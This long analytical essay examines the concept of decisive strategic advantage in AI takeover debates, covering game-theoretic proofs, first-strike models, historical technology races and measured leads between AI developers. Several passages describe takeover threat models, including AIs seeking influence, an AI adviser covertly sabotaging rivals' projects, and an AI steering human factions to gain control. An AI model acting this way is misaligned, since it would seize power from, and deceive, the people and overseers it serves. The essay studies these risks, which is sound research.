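A commenter on Carlsmith's post thought the main threat was humans losing control, which need not involve any AI or group of AIs taking it. The commenter expected the trouble to begin when growing AI capability selects against meaningful human control, with any DSA arriving later as a result. Another commenter asked whether any group of humans has control now, in the relevant sense. If none does, "failure to gain control" might describe the risk better, and the first commenter agreed that this might be true in some cases.

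Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, doubts that an AI catastrophe will look like one malicious system surprising its makers and quickly gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else. He expects machine learning to make society better at getting what it can measure, which may differ from what people want. Training may also produce systems that try to expand their influence, and these could eventually cause sudden breakdowns. Sam Clarke, summarizing the post, describes many AIs gradually taking over work such as law enforcement and running companies, in a world where most people are at first much richer than today. This failure doesn't require a single holder of the advantage or a sudden jump in one system's ability.

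Such a failure may still end with AIs holding an advantage over humanity. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman complained that readers, including a journalist at Vox, thought no robot armies seize control in Christiano's scenarios. He argued that any effective army would by then be robotic, so AIs would end up with more force than even a united humanity could overcome. Christiano agreed that he had been unclear about the end state. But he expected the failure to come before AIs could defeat a united humanity, since "there are easier ways to fail than to win a clean war", and the robot takeover to follow perhaps a year or so later.

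Shulman and Christiano therefore agree that AIs end up with something like Carlsmith's DSA. In the usual takeover story this advantage causes the loss of control, whereas in Christiano's it mostly results from it. He also warned that the gradual part could be brief, because he expects AI capable of catastrophe to appear only shortly before extremely rapid technological change.

The commenters disagreed about whether such a world would be unipolar. Shulman imagined AIs taking over the United States and China while Japan's AIs and robot army stayed under human control, leaving a lasting mixture of AI-controlled and human-controlled states. Wei Dai suggested that AIs might merge to waste less effort on coordination. A country that allowed this might let one AI run its whole economy, and that AI could then gain a decisive advantage over the rest of humanity. Christiano treated this possibility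 as one of several things that could make his scenario worse.

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single human or machine is the cause. In one, automated companies trade with one another until their network can run without any outside company. Critch attributes such outcomes to processes that don't much depend on which agents carry out which parts, and gives wars and economies as examples. tkgilbert, who worked on the idea with him, said one should look at a market's structure, such as its monopolies and regulation, more than at what particular firms do. Having many powers is part of the problem in these stories, and the market itself doesn't have a decisive strategic advantage because it can't decide to use one.

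One objection to stories like Critch's is that an AI that really served its company's owners would not spend the company's resources on something that killed them. The stories therefore depend on AIs that fail to serve their owners, or on owners who accept this failure because more careful companies lose to less careful ones. Either is possible, but both are claims about how companies behave and would need evidence.

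*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts its scenario with one in which AIs act abruptly to secure a DSA. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people. In the United States, for example, about 60 percent of GDP goes to labour. If AI did the work, wages would disappear, and a state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have little reason to listen to its citizens. Organizations that kept humans in charge would lose out to those that didn't. All of this could happen even if every AI followed its instructions exactly.

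Their scenario needs neither a fast takeoff nor a holder of the advantage. Rivalry between states helps drive it, because each state fears falling behind those that hand more power to AI. It does need AI progress to continue, and *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress.

Without a DSA, Kulveit and colleagues also need another reason to call the loss permanent. In Bostrom's story, the winner can stop anyone from reversing it. Kulveit and colleagues instead rely on incentives that reinforce one another. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and shared out the money, citizens would come to depend on the government just as it stopped depending on them. Countries could still restrict AI, but they would give up wealth and might fall behind those that didn't, so the paper expects limits on AI influence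 to work mostly as stopgaps. These incentives are a weaker barrier than a ruler with an invincible army, because enough countries acting together could in principle remove them.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI risks, lists gradual loss of control as a multi-agent risk with no single agent or defining event behind it. That fits the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues well, but a single agent can also cause a gradual loss of control. In another of Sotala's scenarios, Google lets an AI guide its strategy. The AI is officially only an adviser, but its advice makes the company richer and harder for society to stop. It also writes code that subtly sabotages other people's AI projects, until Google is the dominant world power. Sotala classifies this as a single AI with a DSA, although the AI never escaped and people chose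 to follow its advice at every step.

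## Can two rivals hold the advantage at once?

Whether two rivals can both have a DSA depends on what we assume everyone else does while the holder takes over the world, and Bostrom's definition doesn't specify this. The same advantage could be enough if the others notice nothing until it is too late, and useless if they resist with everything they have.

On a *guaranteed* reading, a party has a DSA if it has a plan that would make it dominate the world whatever the others do. On a *default-relative* reading, it has a DSA if it would dominate the world by acting now while the others carry on as before. A party with a guaranteed DSA also has a default-relative one, since the others might carry on as before, but a party with a default-relative DSA may not have a guaranteed one.

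### At most one guaranteed holder

Two rivals can't both hold a guaranteed decisive strategic advantage (DSA) at once. If A and B both did, each would have a plan that ends with it dominating the world whatever the other does. If both carried out their plans, A would end up dominating the world, because its plan works against anything B might do, including B's plan. By the same reasoning, so would B. They can't both dominate the world, so at least one of the plans isn't guaranteed to work.

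The proof does not depend on facts about AI, weapons or the speed of takeoff, but it assumes that domination lasts. If ruling the world for a year were enough, A could be certain of ruling in 2040 and B of ruling in 2050 without contradiction. The proof also assumes that the rivals can affect each other. Bostrom allows that many singletons could exist in the universe at once, provided they are too far apart to affect one another.

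No real plan is certain to work, so a more realistic definition of a DSA would require only a plan that is likely to succeed, such as one that gives a party at least a 90 percent chance of dominating the world whatever the others do. Two rivals couldn't both have such a plan. If both used their plans, each would have at least a 90 percent chance of dominating, but only one of them can dominate, so their chances can't add up to more than 100 percent. The same is true of any threshold above 50 percent. At 50 percent or lower, two evenly matched rivals could both qualify, but hardly anyone would call a 50 percent chance a decisive advantage.

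Game theorists have a general version of this result. An effectivity function lists, for every group of players, the sets of outcomes that the group can bring about. Pauly (2001), in *A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures*, uses the term α-effectivity for the strict kind, in which the group has a joint strategy that works whatever the other players do. This is the guaranteed reading. He calls an effectivity function regular if no group can force a result while everyone outside the group can force the opposite. In a game with one winner, for example, two players can't both be able to force a win. He treats regularity as a basic consistency requirement.

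Wang (2026), in *Beyond Ability*, derives regularity from two simpler rules. The first is that if two groups with no members in common can each force something, together they can force both. The second is that no group can force the impossible. So if one group can force A to win, everyone else can't force A not to win, because the two groups together could then force both.

On the guaranteed reading, it is also possible that no one holds the advantage. Wang's example is matching pennies, a game in which two players each show a coin and the result depends on whether the coins match. Neither player can guarantee either result. Two superintelligent rivals could be in the same position, each far too strong for any human army to defeat but unable to guarantee victory over the other.

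The theory of simple games, which covers voting, allows two separate groups to win at once. A simple game sorts groups of players into winning and losing ones, and adding members to a winning group never makes it lose. Valentiner and Volić (2025), in *The topology of simple games*, call a game proper if, whenever a group wins, the players outside it would lose as a group. In one of their examples of a game that isn't proper, there are four players, and a group wins if it includes at least one of players 1 and 2 and at least one of players 3 and 4. Players 1 and 3 therefore form one winning group, and players 2 and 4 form another.

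*On the Complexity of the Decisive Problem* (2013) reports that some authors who study voting have little interest in improper games, in which two separate groups can both win, because those groups could make contradictory decisions. A badly designed committee could pass two contradictory motions, but two separate groups cannot both take over the same world. So if "winning" means having a guaranteed DSA, the game is always proper.

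Several groups can each hold a guaranteed DSA if they share members. Suppose three states are equally strong, and any two could defeat the third whatever it did. No state has a DSA alone, but each of the three possible pairs has one if its members act together. This doesn't contradict the proof, because any two of the pairs share a state, and that state can't carry out both plans. Since adding members never turns a winning group into a losing one, everyone together has a DSA if anyone does. In his 2019 essay, Kokotajlo asked whether the entire world economy counts as a project with a DSA today. He answered "maybe", but thought the description would be more accurate for a project controlled by a few people. To avoid trivial answers, it is better to ask for the smallest group that has a DSA.

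### Two rivals who could each win by striking first

Two rivals can each have a default-relative DSA at the same time. Suppose two states are far stronger than all others, and each has an AI that has found a way to disable the other's weapons and computers within an hour. Either state's attack succeeds if the other hasn't launched its own, but if both attack, they ruin each other.

| | B waits | B strikes |
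|---|---|---|
| A waits | Both carry on as before | B dominates |
| A strikes | A dominates | Ruin for both |

If B waits, A can dominate the world by striking, and if A waits, B can. So each has a default-relative DSA. Neither has a guaranteed one, because a strike leads to ruin if the other side strikes too. But each state can strike to guarantee that the other won't dominate. Wang calls this adverse determination, which means that a party can't force a result but can force its opposite. The option to strike is enough to deny the rival a guaranteed DSA, even though using it could destroy the state that strikes.

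The table doesn't depend on what the two states want. Pauly's effectivity functions also leave out preferences. They describe what groups can achieve, and predicting what groups will do also requires knowing their preferences. Suppose each state prefers peace to conquering the other, and mutual ruin to living under the other's rule. Let each value peace at 0, conquering the other at −10, mutual ruin at −80 and defeat at −100. A state that is sure the other will wait should also wait. But if it thinks the other will strike with probability *p*, waiting is worth −100*p* and striking is worth −10 − 70*p*, so it should strike if *p* is more than one in three.

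With these numbers, two states that both want peace could ruin each other out of fear. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that worries about a first strike might make real states quick to attack in a crisis, even if the worries were unjustified.

A real first strike might also fail to disarm the victim. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a nuclear first strike as just worthwhile when

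π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* = 0

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the other side's arsenal before it can retaliate, *V* is the value of winning, *D* is the damage from retaliation, and *I* is a loss the attacker suffers whether or not the strike succeeds. If *I* is zero and *D* is 100, then for the strike to be worthwhile, winning has to be worth about 11 if the strike is 90 percent reliable, 100 if it is 50 percent reliable, and 900 if it is 10 percent reliable. As the other side becomes better able to retaliate, a default-relative DSA shrinks and eventually disappears.

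The paper contrasts this with a race to build AGI, where it argues there is no credible second strike. If the leader's AI is misaligned, the follower suffers the full disaster too, even if it chose to wait. In that model, a worse disaster doesn't make the leader more reluctant to deploy its AI.

The default-relative reading also requires us to specify the default. If B's missiles launch automatically when sensors detect an attack, carrying on as before includes retaliating. Rivals who see a DSA coming might also act quite differently than before. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that we should expect states to consider both sabotage and physical attacks to avoid subservience to an opponent's AI. It also argues that, with current levels of security, nobody can prevent a well-resourced state from stealing the leading model.

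*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives reasons to doubt that states would attack. Cyberattacks might not be enough, and the two leading countries in AI, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. But according to the paper, states might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a DSA, as the United States risked it in the Cuban missile crisis. The paper says this is especially likely if the rival's AIs were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. So a laboratory could have a DSA if nobody interfered but not if other governments responded as they probably would.

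Bostrom's usage mostly fits the guaranteed reading. He holds that when projects finish their takeoffs close together, none of them has a DSA, whereas on the default-relative reading two such projects could each have one. His takeover story is harder to classify, because the machine succeeds partly by preparing in secret. On the guaranteed reading, the machine doesn't have a DSA until discovery could no longer stop it.

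### What Kokotajlo conceded in 2019

In the comments on Kokotajlo's 2019 essay, the reader who doubted that a German army of 1939 could have kept moving in 1910 also saw no reason why two entities couldn't have a DSA simultaneously. The reader's example was the United States and the Soviet Union, which both had nuclear arsenals big enough to cause extinction. Kokotajlo replied that he liked the point about a DSA being "potentially multiple & simultaneous".

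The arsenals are a poor example, though. They let each superpower destroy the other but not rule it, and the EA Forum page warns against confusing destruction with rule. Neither superpower had a DSA even in the default-relative sense, if the other's normal routine included being ready to retaliate. But the reader's conclusion is right for two states that could each disarm the other by striking first.

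Kokotajlo's later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* describes a DSA as roughly when "one faction or entity" has the capability to take over the world. "One" may just mean "some" here. If it means "only one", it changes nothing on the guaranteed reading, which already allows at most one holder among rivals. On the default-relative reading, neither state in the first-strike game would then have a DSA, although each could take over if the other waited.

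The same reader expected a slow takeoff to produce several AGIs, each able to take over at a different time. Each would let its chance pass because it was unsure of the outcome. Successive holders are consistent with both readings, because what a group can force changes as the world changes. Pauly's model accordingly gives each state of the world its own effectivity function.

Suppose that in March one laboratory could take over the world whatever anyone did, but doesn't. In July a second laboratory invents a defence against the first one's method, along with a better method. The first laboratory is the only holder of the advantage in March, and the second is the only holder in July. The proof rules out two guaranteed holders at the same moment, but there could be several in the same year. The advantage can change hands only if the previous holder has not taken over, since a ruler of the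 world would have shut the second laboratory down.

Any claim about whether holders would let their windows pass is a forecast. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Govind Pimpale argues that an actor willing to use a DSA has a strong incentive to take the first one that works, because its competitors might catch up and it might never get another. But his actor is nearly certain of success, while the reader's AGIs are unsure. Pimpale and the reader could both be right, and if so, the number of unused windows would depend on how confident the holders were.

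Another commenter on the 2019 essay imagined an AI that is far from superintelligent but very good at choosing targets and planning a nuclear war. It adds 1,000 Elo points to whichever of the United States, Russia and China gets it first, a lead that corresponds to winning about 99.7 percent of the time. The commenter thought that the country would have a temporary DSA but would probably not risk a first strike. Someone replied that the country's leaders would only have to be convinced that they had the advantage, even if the AI couldn't actually win. Two governments could each be convinced that they had a guaranteed DSA, although at most one of them could be right.

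### Pimpale's redefinition

Pimpale wants to judge whether particular technologies would give an actor a DSA, and he thinks Bostrom's definition is too broad for that. He describes a DSA in Bostrom's sense as the ability to create a singleton and use it to dictate the future, which is more specific than the ability to achieve world domination. He proposes that an actor has a DSA if it has the "unilateral ability and plausible political will" to keep developing its own technology while stopping everyone else from developing stronger technology.

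This definition replaces domination with a technological lead that nobody can overturn. Pimpale argues that in a slow takeoff, an actor that can permanently halt its rivals' attacks and technological development will eventually dominate the world. That is a forecast, so under his definition the holder of a DSA is not necessarily able to take over the world. For example, a state might be able to freeze every other country's technology at its present level but still be unable to rule those that have nuclear missiles.

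Pimpale handles this case with a separate requirement. Under mutually assured destruction, nobody strikes first because the victim would strike back. This deterrence works only if the victim's leaders are able and willing to retaliate, enough of their weapons survive, and the retaliation hurts the attacker in a way it cares about. He says a DSA must undermine at least one of these conditions, since otherwise the threat of retaliation would deter the holder. The requirement is sensible, but it isn't part of his stated definition, so a reader who uses only the definition will count some states as holders that he would not.

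His definition doesn't settle whether there can be two holders either. "Unilateral" means that the actor needs no help, and each state in the first-strike game could win without help. Even the guaranteed reading doesn't quite rule out two holders. Two rivals can't both halt each other's development while continuing their own, but Pimpale's final wording requires only that no rival develops *stronger* technology. Two states that could instantly copy each other's every advance would stay level for ever, and both might come close to meeting that requirement.

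Pimpale's other change is to make willingness part of the definition. Bostrom separates having a DSA from being willing to use it, but Pimpale thinks a capability that an actor would never use, even in retaliation, can hardly count as one. He gives the example of a biological weapon that would kill 99 percent of humanity and spare a chosen few who were immune. Some terrorist groups might find that acceptable, but a democracy would not, so the weapon could give a DSA to such a group but not to the democracy. Similarly, the 2019 commenter thought the American defeat in Afghanistan showed that capabilities and goals are harder to separate than people usually assume.

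By Pimpale's definition, a holder might plausibly use its advantage. Bostrom has to argue for this from the holder's appetite for risk, its rules and the cost of conquest. Pimpale needs the same evidence earlier, to decide who is a holder.

The American nuclear monopoly shows how Bostrom's and Pimpale's definitions differ. Pimpale recounts that senior military officers were among those who advocated preventive war before the Soviet Union could retaliate effectively, and that Eisenhower balked at the expected number of deaths. On Bostrom's definition, the United States may have had a DSA and declined to use it. On Pimpale's, whether it had one depends on how plausible it was that an American president would agree to such a war, so an election could have given the country a DSA or taken it away without any change in its weapons.

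Including willingness in the definition makes sense for a government deciding which threats to worry about. It works less well for AI takeover, where Carlsmith wants to identify the point at which human safety starts to depend on what AIs choose. An AI that could take over but would never want to is past that point, yet it has no DSA by Pimpale's definition.

Pimpale also allows a DSA to come from a treaty. If an enforceable agreement set up a joint international AI project and punished countries that defected, he would say that the leaders of the participating countries collectively had a DSA. In Bostrom's account, a singleton can form without a DSA, for example as a world republic founded by agreement. But in Pimpale's terms, the republic's founders would gain a DSA as soon as they could enforce the agreement.

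| Claim | Bostrom's definition | Pimpale's definition |
|---|---|---|
| The holder could dominate the world | True by definition | Forecast |
| The holder could stop rivals from overtaking it | True by definition, if domination has to last | True by definition |
| The holder might plausibly use its advantage | Forecast | True by definition |
| The holder will use its advantage | Forecast | Forecast |
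| There is at most one holder among rivals | Only on the guaranteed reading | Only on the guaranteed reading, and only if rivals can't stay level |

Pimpale also distinguishes public capabilities, which still work when everyone knows about them, from covert ones, which work only while they stay secret. Nuclear weapons are public, and a drone swarm that an AI laboratory hides from its government is covert. A covert capability can give its owner only a default-relative DSA, because a guaranteed DSA must hold whatever the others do, and they might find the hidden capability. Two laboratories could therefore each have a default-relative DSA without knowing about the other's. A public capability could support a guaranteed DSA, but many, such as nuclear weapons, don't.

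The guaranteed reading can be too strict here. If a government has no reason to suspect the laboratory, it may be very unlikely to search the warehouse, and anyone worried about a coup would want to count the swarm as a serious danger. Under the default-relative reading, it does count, although one tip-off could remove the danger and a second laboratory might have a swarm too.

### From a sole holder to a unipolar world, and back

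Suppose one state has a guaranteed DSA, so that none of its rivals has one. If it never uses its advantage or threatens to, the other countries keep their armies, collect their taxes and make their own alliances, so the world is not yet unipolar. But it isn't multipolar either, if that means that no actor *can* impose its will on the rest. A forecast that offers only "unipolar" and "multipolar" therefore leaves out a world with an unused DSA.

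The world becomes unipolar if the holder of a DSA takes over or if the others give in. Pimpale notes that a public capability might never have to be used, because the threat alone can make other actors back down. They might give in only partly, for example by accepting inspections of their AI laboratories while still running their own economies and armies. Whether the holder becomes the dominant actor depends on how much they concede, which the definition of a DSA doesn't specify. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares the power of a country that alone had superintelligence with that of the Spanish invaders over the Aztecs, but concludes only that such a country "could reshape world affairs on its own terms".

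The same paper warns that some leaders who face this prospect may turn to preventive action. Against a state that already has a guaranteed DSA, such action is too late by definition. It can work only earlier, while the leading state's advantage still depends on its rivals leaving it alone. But rivals might misjudge the timing and attack a holder that had intended to leave them in peace. The attack would fail and might persuade the holder to take over after all.

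In the other direction, the link from a singleton to a DSA is much closer to a definition. A singleton must be able to stop any threat to its supremacy, whatever challengers try. It also controls the main features of its domain, so it has something very close to world domination and can keep it. The proof about rivals therefore applies to singletons too, and two of them can't exist within reach of each other.

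The first of two gaps in the link is that effective control over major features may fall short of complete domination. A world federation might control taxes, borders and weapons but have no way to dictate what people believe or whom they marry. Bostrom also describes a machine singleton that the people living under it would hardly notice, because it does little more than guarantee their security. Such a machine has a DSA if it could do far more but chooses not to, but it is less clear whether it has one if it could never do more than enforce security, taxes and borders.

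The other gap concerns singletons that aren't agents in the ordinary sense, such as Bostrom's universal moral code. The people who follow the code could together overpower any dissenter. But if the code forbids conquest, they couldn't conquer anyone without abandoning the code that makes them a singleton.

The link also holds only while the singleton lasts. Bostrom writes only that a singleton might be perpetually stable, for example if surveillance and mind-control technologies could prevent internal challenges, whereas Pimpale describes a singleton as a permanent world government. If a rebellious province built a weapon that the singleton couldn't counter, the singleton would lose its guaranteed DSA and stop being a singleton at the same moment.

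## How long a lead would have to be, and what leads have been seen

By definition, a singleton can stop any challenger, but a project that is only ahead has to stop its rivals before they catch up. Whether it can depends on how long its lead lasts and how much it can do in that time.

Suppose two projects go through the same takeoff, but one starts later. Let *L* be the time between their starts and *T* the length of the takeoff. If *L* is longer than *T*, the leader finishes before the follower starts. Otherwise the two takeoffs overlap for *T* − *L*.

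With a two-month lead and a takeoff that lasts a week, the leader finishes nearly eight weeks before the follower starts. If the takeoff lasts six months, the two takeoffs overlap for four months, and the follower is two-thirds of the way through when the leader finishes. If it lasts three years, they overlap for 34 months, and the follower is 94 percent of the way through.

In all three cases the follower finishes two months after the leader, so a faster takeoff makes the follower weaker during those two months but doesn't lengthen them. If the follower can defend itself once it is a fraction *f* of the way through its takeoff, the leader's window to act after finishing its own takeoff is *L* − (1 − *f*)*T*. The table gives that window in days for a two-month lead. A negative number means that the follower could defend itself before the leader finished.

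| Length of takeoff | Follower can defend itself halfway through | Nine-tenths of the way through | Only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 57 | 60 | 61 |
| Six months | −30 | 43 | 61 |
| Three years | −487 | −49 | 61 |

The same formula applies to Bostrom's example, in which the leader is six months ahead and the takeoff lasts twelve months. If the follower is helpless until the crossover, three-quarters of the way through the takeoff, the leader's window is 6 − 3 = 3 months. In a three-year takeoff, a two-month lead is useful only if the follower stays helpless until the last two months.

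*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) gives a reason to doubt that followers would be helpless for so long. It argues that there may be no single level of ability at which an AI becomes dominant, and that AIs only a little less intelligent than the leader might be able to resist it. If so, *f* is well below one, and a short lead is decisive only in a very fast takeoff. The paper also points out that rivals might make breakthroughs by accident if the leader takes long enough.

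The formula assumes that both projects take equally long. A follower would need less time if it copied the leader and more if the leader sabotaged it. *L* is the lead in clock time, and it can shrink while the leader's lead in ideas grows.

### Turning a lead into power

A lead is useful only if the leader can use its AI to gain control over its rivals before losing the lead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a list of research questions, treats this as a separate stage. It expects a national project to automate AI development first, and then the development of other technologies that could give it a decisive strategic advantage. It leaves open how intelligent the AI would have to be, and whether destroying a rival's nuclear weapons and AI systems would be enough. It also asks whether a state could win without violence, through extremely good persuasion or economic strength.

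These routes would take very different amounts of time. If the leader's AI could disable every rival's computers in a week, a two-month lead and a one-week takeoff would be enough. If the leader needed a missile shield that took two years to build, the same lead would be far too short, because the rival would finish its own takeoff 22 months before the shield was ready.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is the best-known defender of the view that a short lead could be enough. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, he claims that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of positions on AI strategy, quotes him as saying that if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because a few months could separate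 roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI.

This is a claim about *L* and *T*, and the table supports it if *T* is short enough. But the survey also quotes him as expecting armies without superintelligence to become hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years". A rival only a few months behind would have its own superintelligence before then. For his conclusion to follow, the leader must be able to stop the rival within months, using something other than a new generation of weapons, or its lead must grow a great deal on the way. He may be right about either, but a rapid intelligence explosion isn't enough to show it.

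### Gaps in past technology races

Bostrom estimates plausible leads from six races between the United States and the Soviet Union. His figures match the historical dates if we use the events he had in mind.

| Technology | Leader | Follower | Gap in months (Bostrom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 36 |
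| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile in service | United States, September 1959 | Soviet Union, January 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

Three of the gaps depend on which event counts as a country's first success. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion in August 1953, and counting that test would cut the 36-month gap to nine months. The American flight of May 1961 did not reach orbit. The first American orbited the Earth in February 1962, which would make the gap ten months. If we date intercontinental missiles from their first long-range flights, the Soviet Union was ahead by about fifteen months, having flown one in 1957, against 1958 for the United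 States. Bostrom himself calls such gaps somewhat arbitrary.

Bostrom summarizes the gaps as a few months to a few years, but three are four months or less and the other three are three years or more. All six are longer than a one-week takeoff, three are longer than a six-month takeoff, and two are longer than a three-year takeoff. This small record supports his claim that two fast takeoffs would be unlikely to overlap, and it leaves whether moderate takeoffs would overlap about as open as he does.

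Six races between the same two countries are weak evidence for a forecast about AI companies. Both countries wanted these technologies badly, spied on each other and could learn a lot from seeing that the other had succeeded. A race with more entrants would also tend to have a smaller gap between first and second. Bostrom notes that if the finishing times of many projects follow a bell curve, the first two are likely to finish close together. But he doesn't expect many serious competitors, since most strategic technologies have had only a handful.

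Older leads were much longer. China kept the secret of silk for more than two thousand years, punishing anyone who revealed it with death, and Europeans learned to make porcelain about a thousand years after the Chinese did. Neither lead let China rule the world. To give a decisive strategic advantage, a lead therefore has to be in something that can defeat armies, however long it lasts.

The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru are the usual example of a lead that beat armies. Commenters on KatjaGrace's summary of Bostrom's chapter disputed how much of the Spanish success was due to technology. SteveG pointed out that the Spanish brought diseases to which they were immune and took enemy leaders hostage, and another commenter added that many local rebels joined them. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find allies too, for instance by advising one side in a war between human factions and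 ending up in charge of the winner.

His reply is a good account of how an AI might win, but these conquests are very weak evidence about a lead of months. Wheeled vehicles appeared in Europe and Mesopotamia around 3500 BC and reached the Americas only after Columbus, so the Spanish lead in that one technology was about five thousand years. People in the Americas did have wheels before then, but only on toys.

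### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had a 49-month lead in nuclear weapons, from July 1945 to August 1949. Bostrom thinks this may have given it a decisive military advantage or the chance of one, and describes two ways it might have used its position. One was to build as many bombs as possible and threaten to destroy the nuclear industry of any country that tried to catch up. Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann were among those who advocated a first strike or the threat of one. The other was to trade its monopoly for a stronger world government.

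The United States proposed a version of the trade in 1946, called the Baruch Plan. An international agency would have controlled uranium mining and nuclear technology, and the permanent members of the UN Security Council would have given up their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union, and he rejected the plan.

The commenter JoshuaFox thought the United States could have dominated the world by dropping its few atomic bombs on Soviet cities and quickly building more while the Soviet Union was off balance. Lumifer disagreed because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a huge area, much of its army and most of its factories to Germany in 1941 and 1942. It also had a good air force and air defences, and there were no intercontinental missiles to get past them. Lumifer guessed that losing a few cities would just have given Stalin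 a reason to overrun the rest of Europe. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* also holds that the American lead was too small to give it a dominant position. Another commenter added that keeping control of the world would have been very hard even after winning.

These people agree on how long the lead lasted but not on what the United States could have done with it. Lumifer's objection is strongest for 1945, when there were only a few bombs. It is weaker for 1948, because the country could have spent the three years in between building little but bombs and bombers. Bostrom's wording allows for this, since a country may be in a position to achieve an advantage it doesn't yet have. In that case, the United States could have turned its monopoly into a DSA if it had started early and worked fast enough.

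We can't tell from what happened whether an American conquest would have succeeded, because the United States didn't try. Larks attributed this to the human dislike of risky bets, which Bostrom thinks an AI might not share. KatjaGrace commented that even a successful conquest wouldn't have shown that a small group could do the same.

The monopoly also differs from a lead in AI because an atomic bomb can't help design or build the next one. The American lead didn't grow by itself, and Soviet spies helped to shorten it. An AI that does research could in principle extend its owner's lead, so four years at the front of AI may give a much greater advantage than four years of nuclear monopoly. Still, people who have thought about it disagree about whether the monopoly could have let the United States rule other countries.

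### Gaps between AI developers

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single score for each language model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The news site The Decoder reported in *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* that the lead had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

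These figures are for individual models, and a company that replaces its own best model keeps its lead. In Epoch's scores up to June 2026, OpenAI took first place in August 2025 with GPT-5, at 150.0. It stayed there for the next ten months, apart from 23 days late in 2025 when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead. So seven weeks is too short an estimate of how long a company stays in front.

But OpenAI was often ahead by less than the uncertainty in the scores. Its clearest lead began on 23 April 2026, when it released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.3. The best model from any other company scored 156.3. The lead lasted 47 days, close to the two months in the table of windows. It ended when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 161.0, with almost the same error range.

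Small revisions to the index can also change which company led. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 in an earlier edition, which would have put Google first for two weeks in February and March 2026. In a later edition it scored 155.1, which was too low for it ever to have led.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses the Arena leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two answers. It puts the companies even closer together and in a different order. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. With a 22-point lead, Anthropic's answer should beat OpenAI's about 53 percent of the time. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was 79 points behind Anthropic, so its answer should still beat Anthropic's about 39 percent of the time. OpenAI ranked fourth on this measure in the same month that it ranked first on Epoch's. Kokotajlo used the same kind of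 points to compare armies, but Arena points measure only which answers voters prefer.

The best closed models, which only their owners can run, have a longer lead over the best open-weight models, which anybody can download. Epoch once estimated this lead at three months on average, or about seven index points. For the months since January 2026, it estimates four months and eight points. The lead may have grown a little, but a one-month difference is too small to be sure.

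The measured length of a lead depends heavily on the index used. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that, on an index compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. On Epoch's index, the first closed model to score at least as high as GLM-5.2's 152.7 was Gemini 3 Pro, seven months earlier.

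Both figures are backward-looking. *How far behind are open models?* distinguishes two questions: how old is the closed model that today's best open model has just matched, and how long will open models take to match today's best closed model? Whether a leader has time to act depends on the second, but only the first can be answered at the time. In June 2026, yaroslavvb's index gave GLM-5.2 a score of 51 and the best closed model 60, and nobody could then say how many months it would take to close the nine-point gap.

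Followers also seem to need less computing to catch up than leaders need to advance. Epoch's rough estimates are that DeepSeek used about a seventh as much computing to train V4 Pro as OpenAI used to train GPT-5, though Epoch calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. V4 Pro almost exactly matched GPT-5's score in April 2026, eight and a half months after GPT-5. We would expect this if a good part of the leader's progress reaches its rivals.

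If a takeoff began among companies like these, *L* would probably be between a few weeks and several months. With that lead, a one-week takeoff would finish before the next company's began, but three-year takeoffs would overlap for most of their length. Nobody knows whether the gap at the start of a takeoff would be similar to the gaps between chatbots' test results.

### Leads that nobody outside can see

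Rankings like Epoch's can mislead because they include hardly anything that a company keeps to itself. In 1976 and 1978, academics discovered two of the most important ideas in modern cryptography, but cryptographers at Britain's communications security agency had known them since the early 1970s. Anyone measuring the gap from published papers would have put the academics first.

A milder case has already occurred with language models. Epoch's table dates the announcement of o3, another OpenAI model, to December 2024 and its release to April 2025. Outsiders knew about it for about four months before they could use it, and OpenAI must have had it for some time before announcing it. That four-month delay is longer than the typical stay at the top of the rankings.

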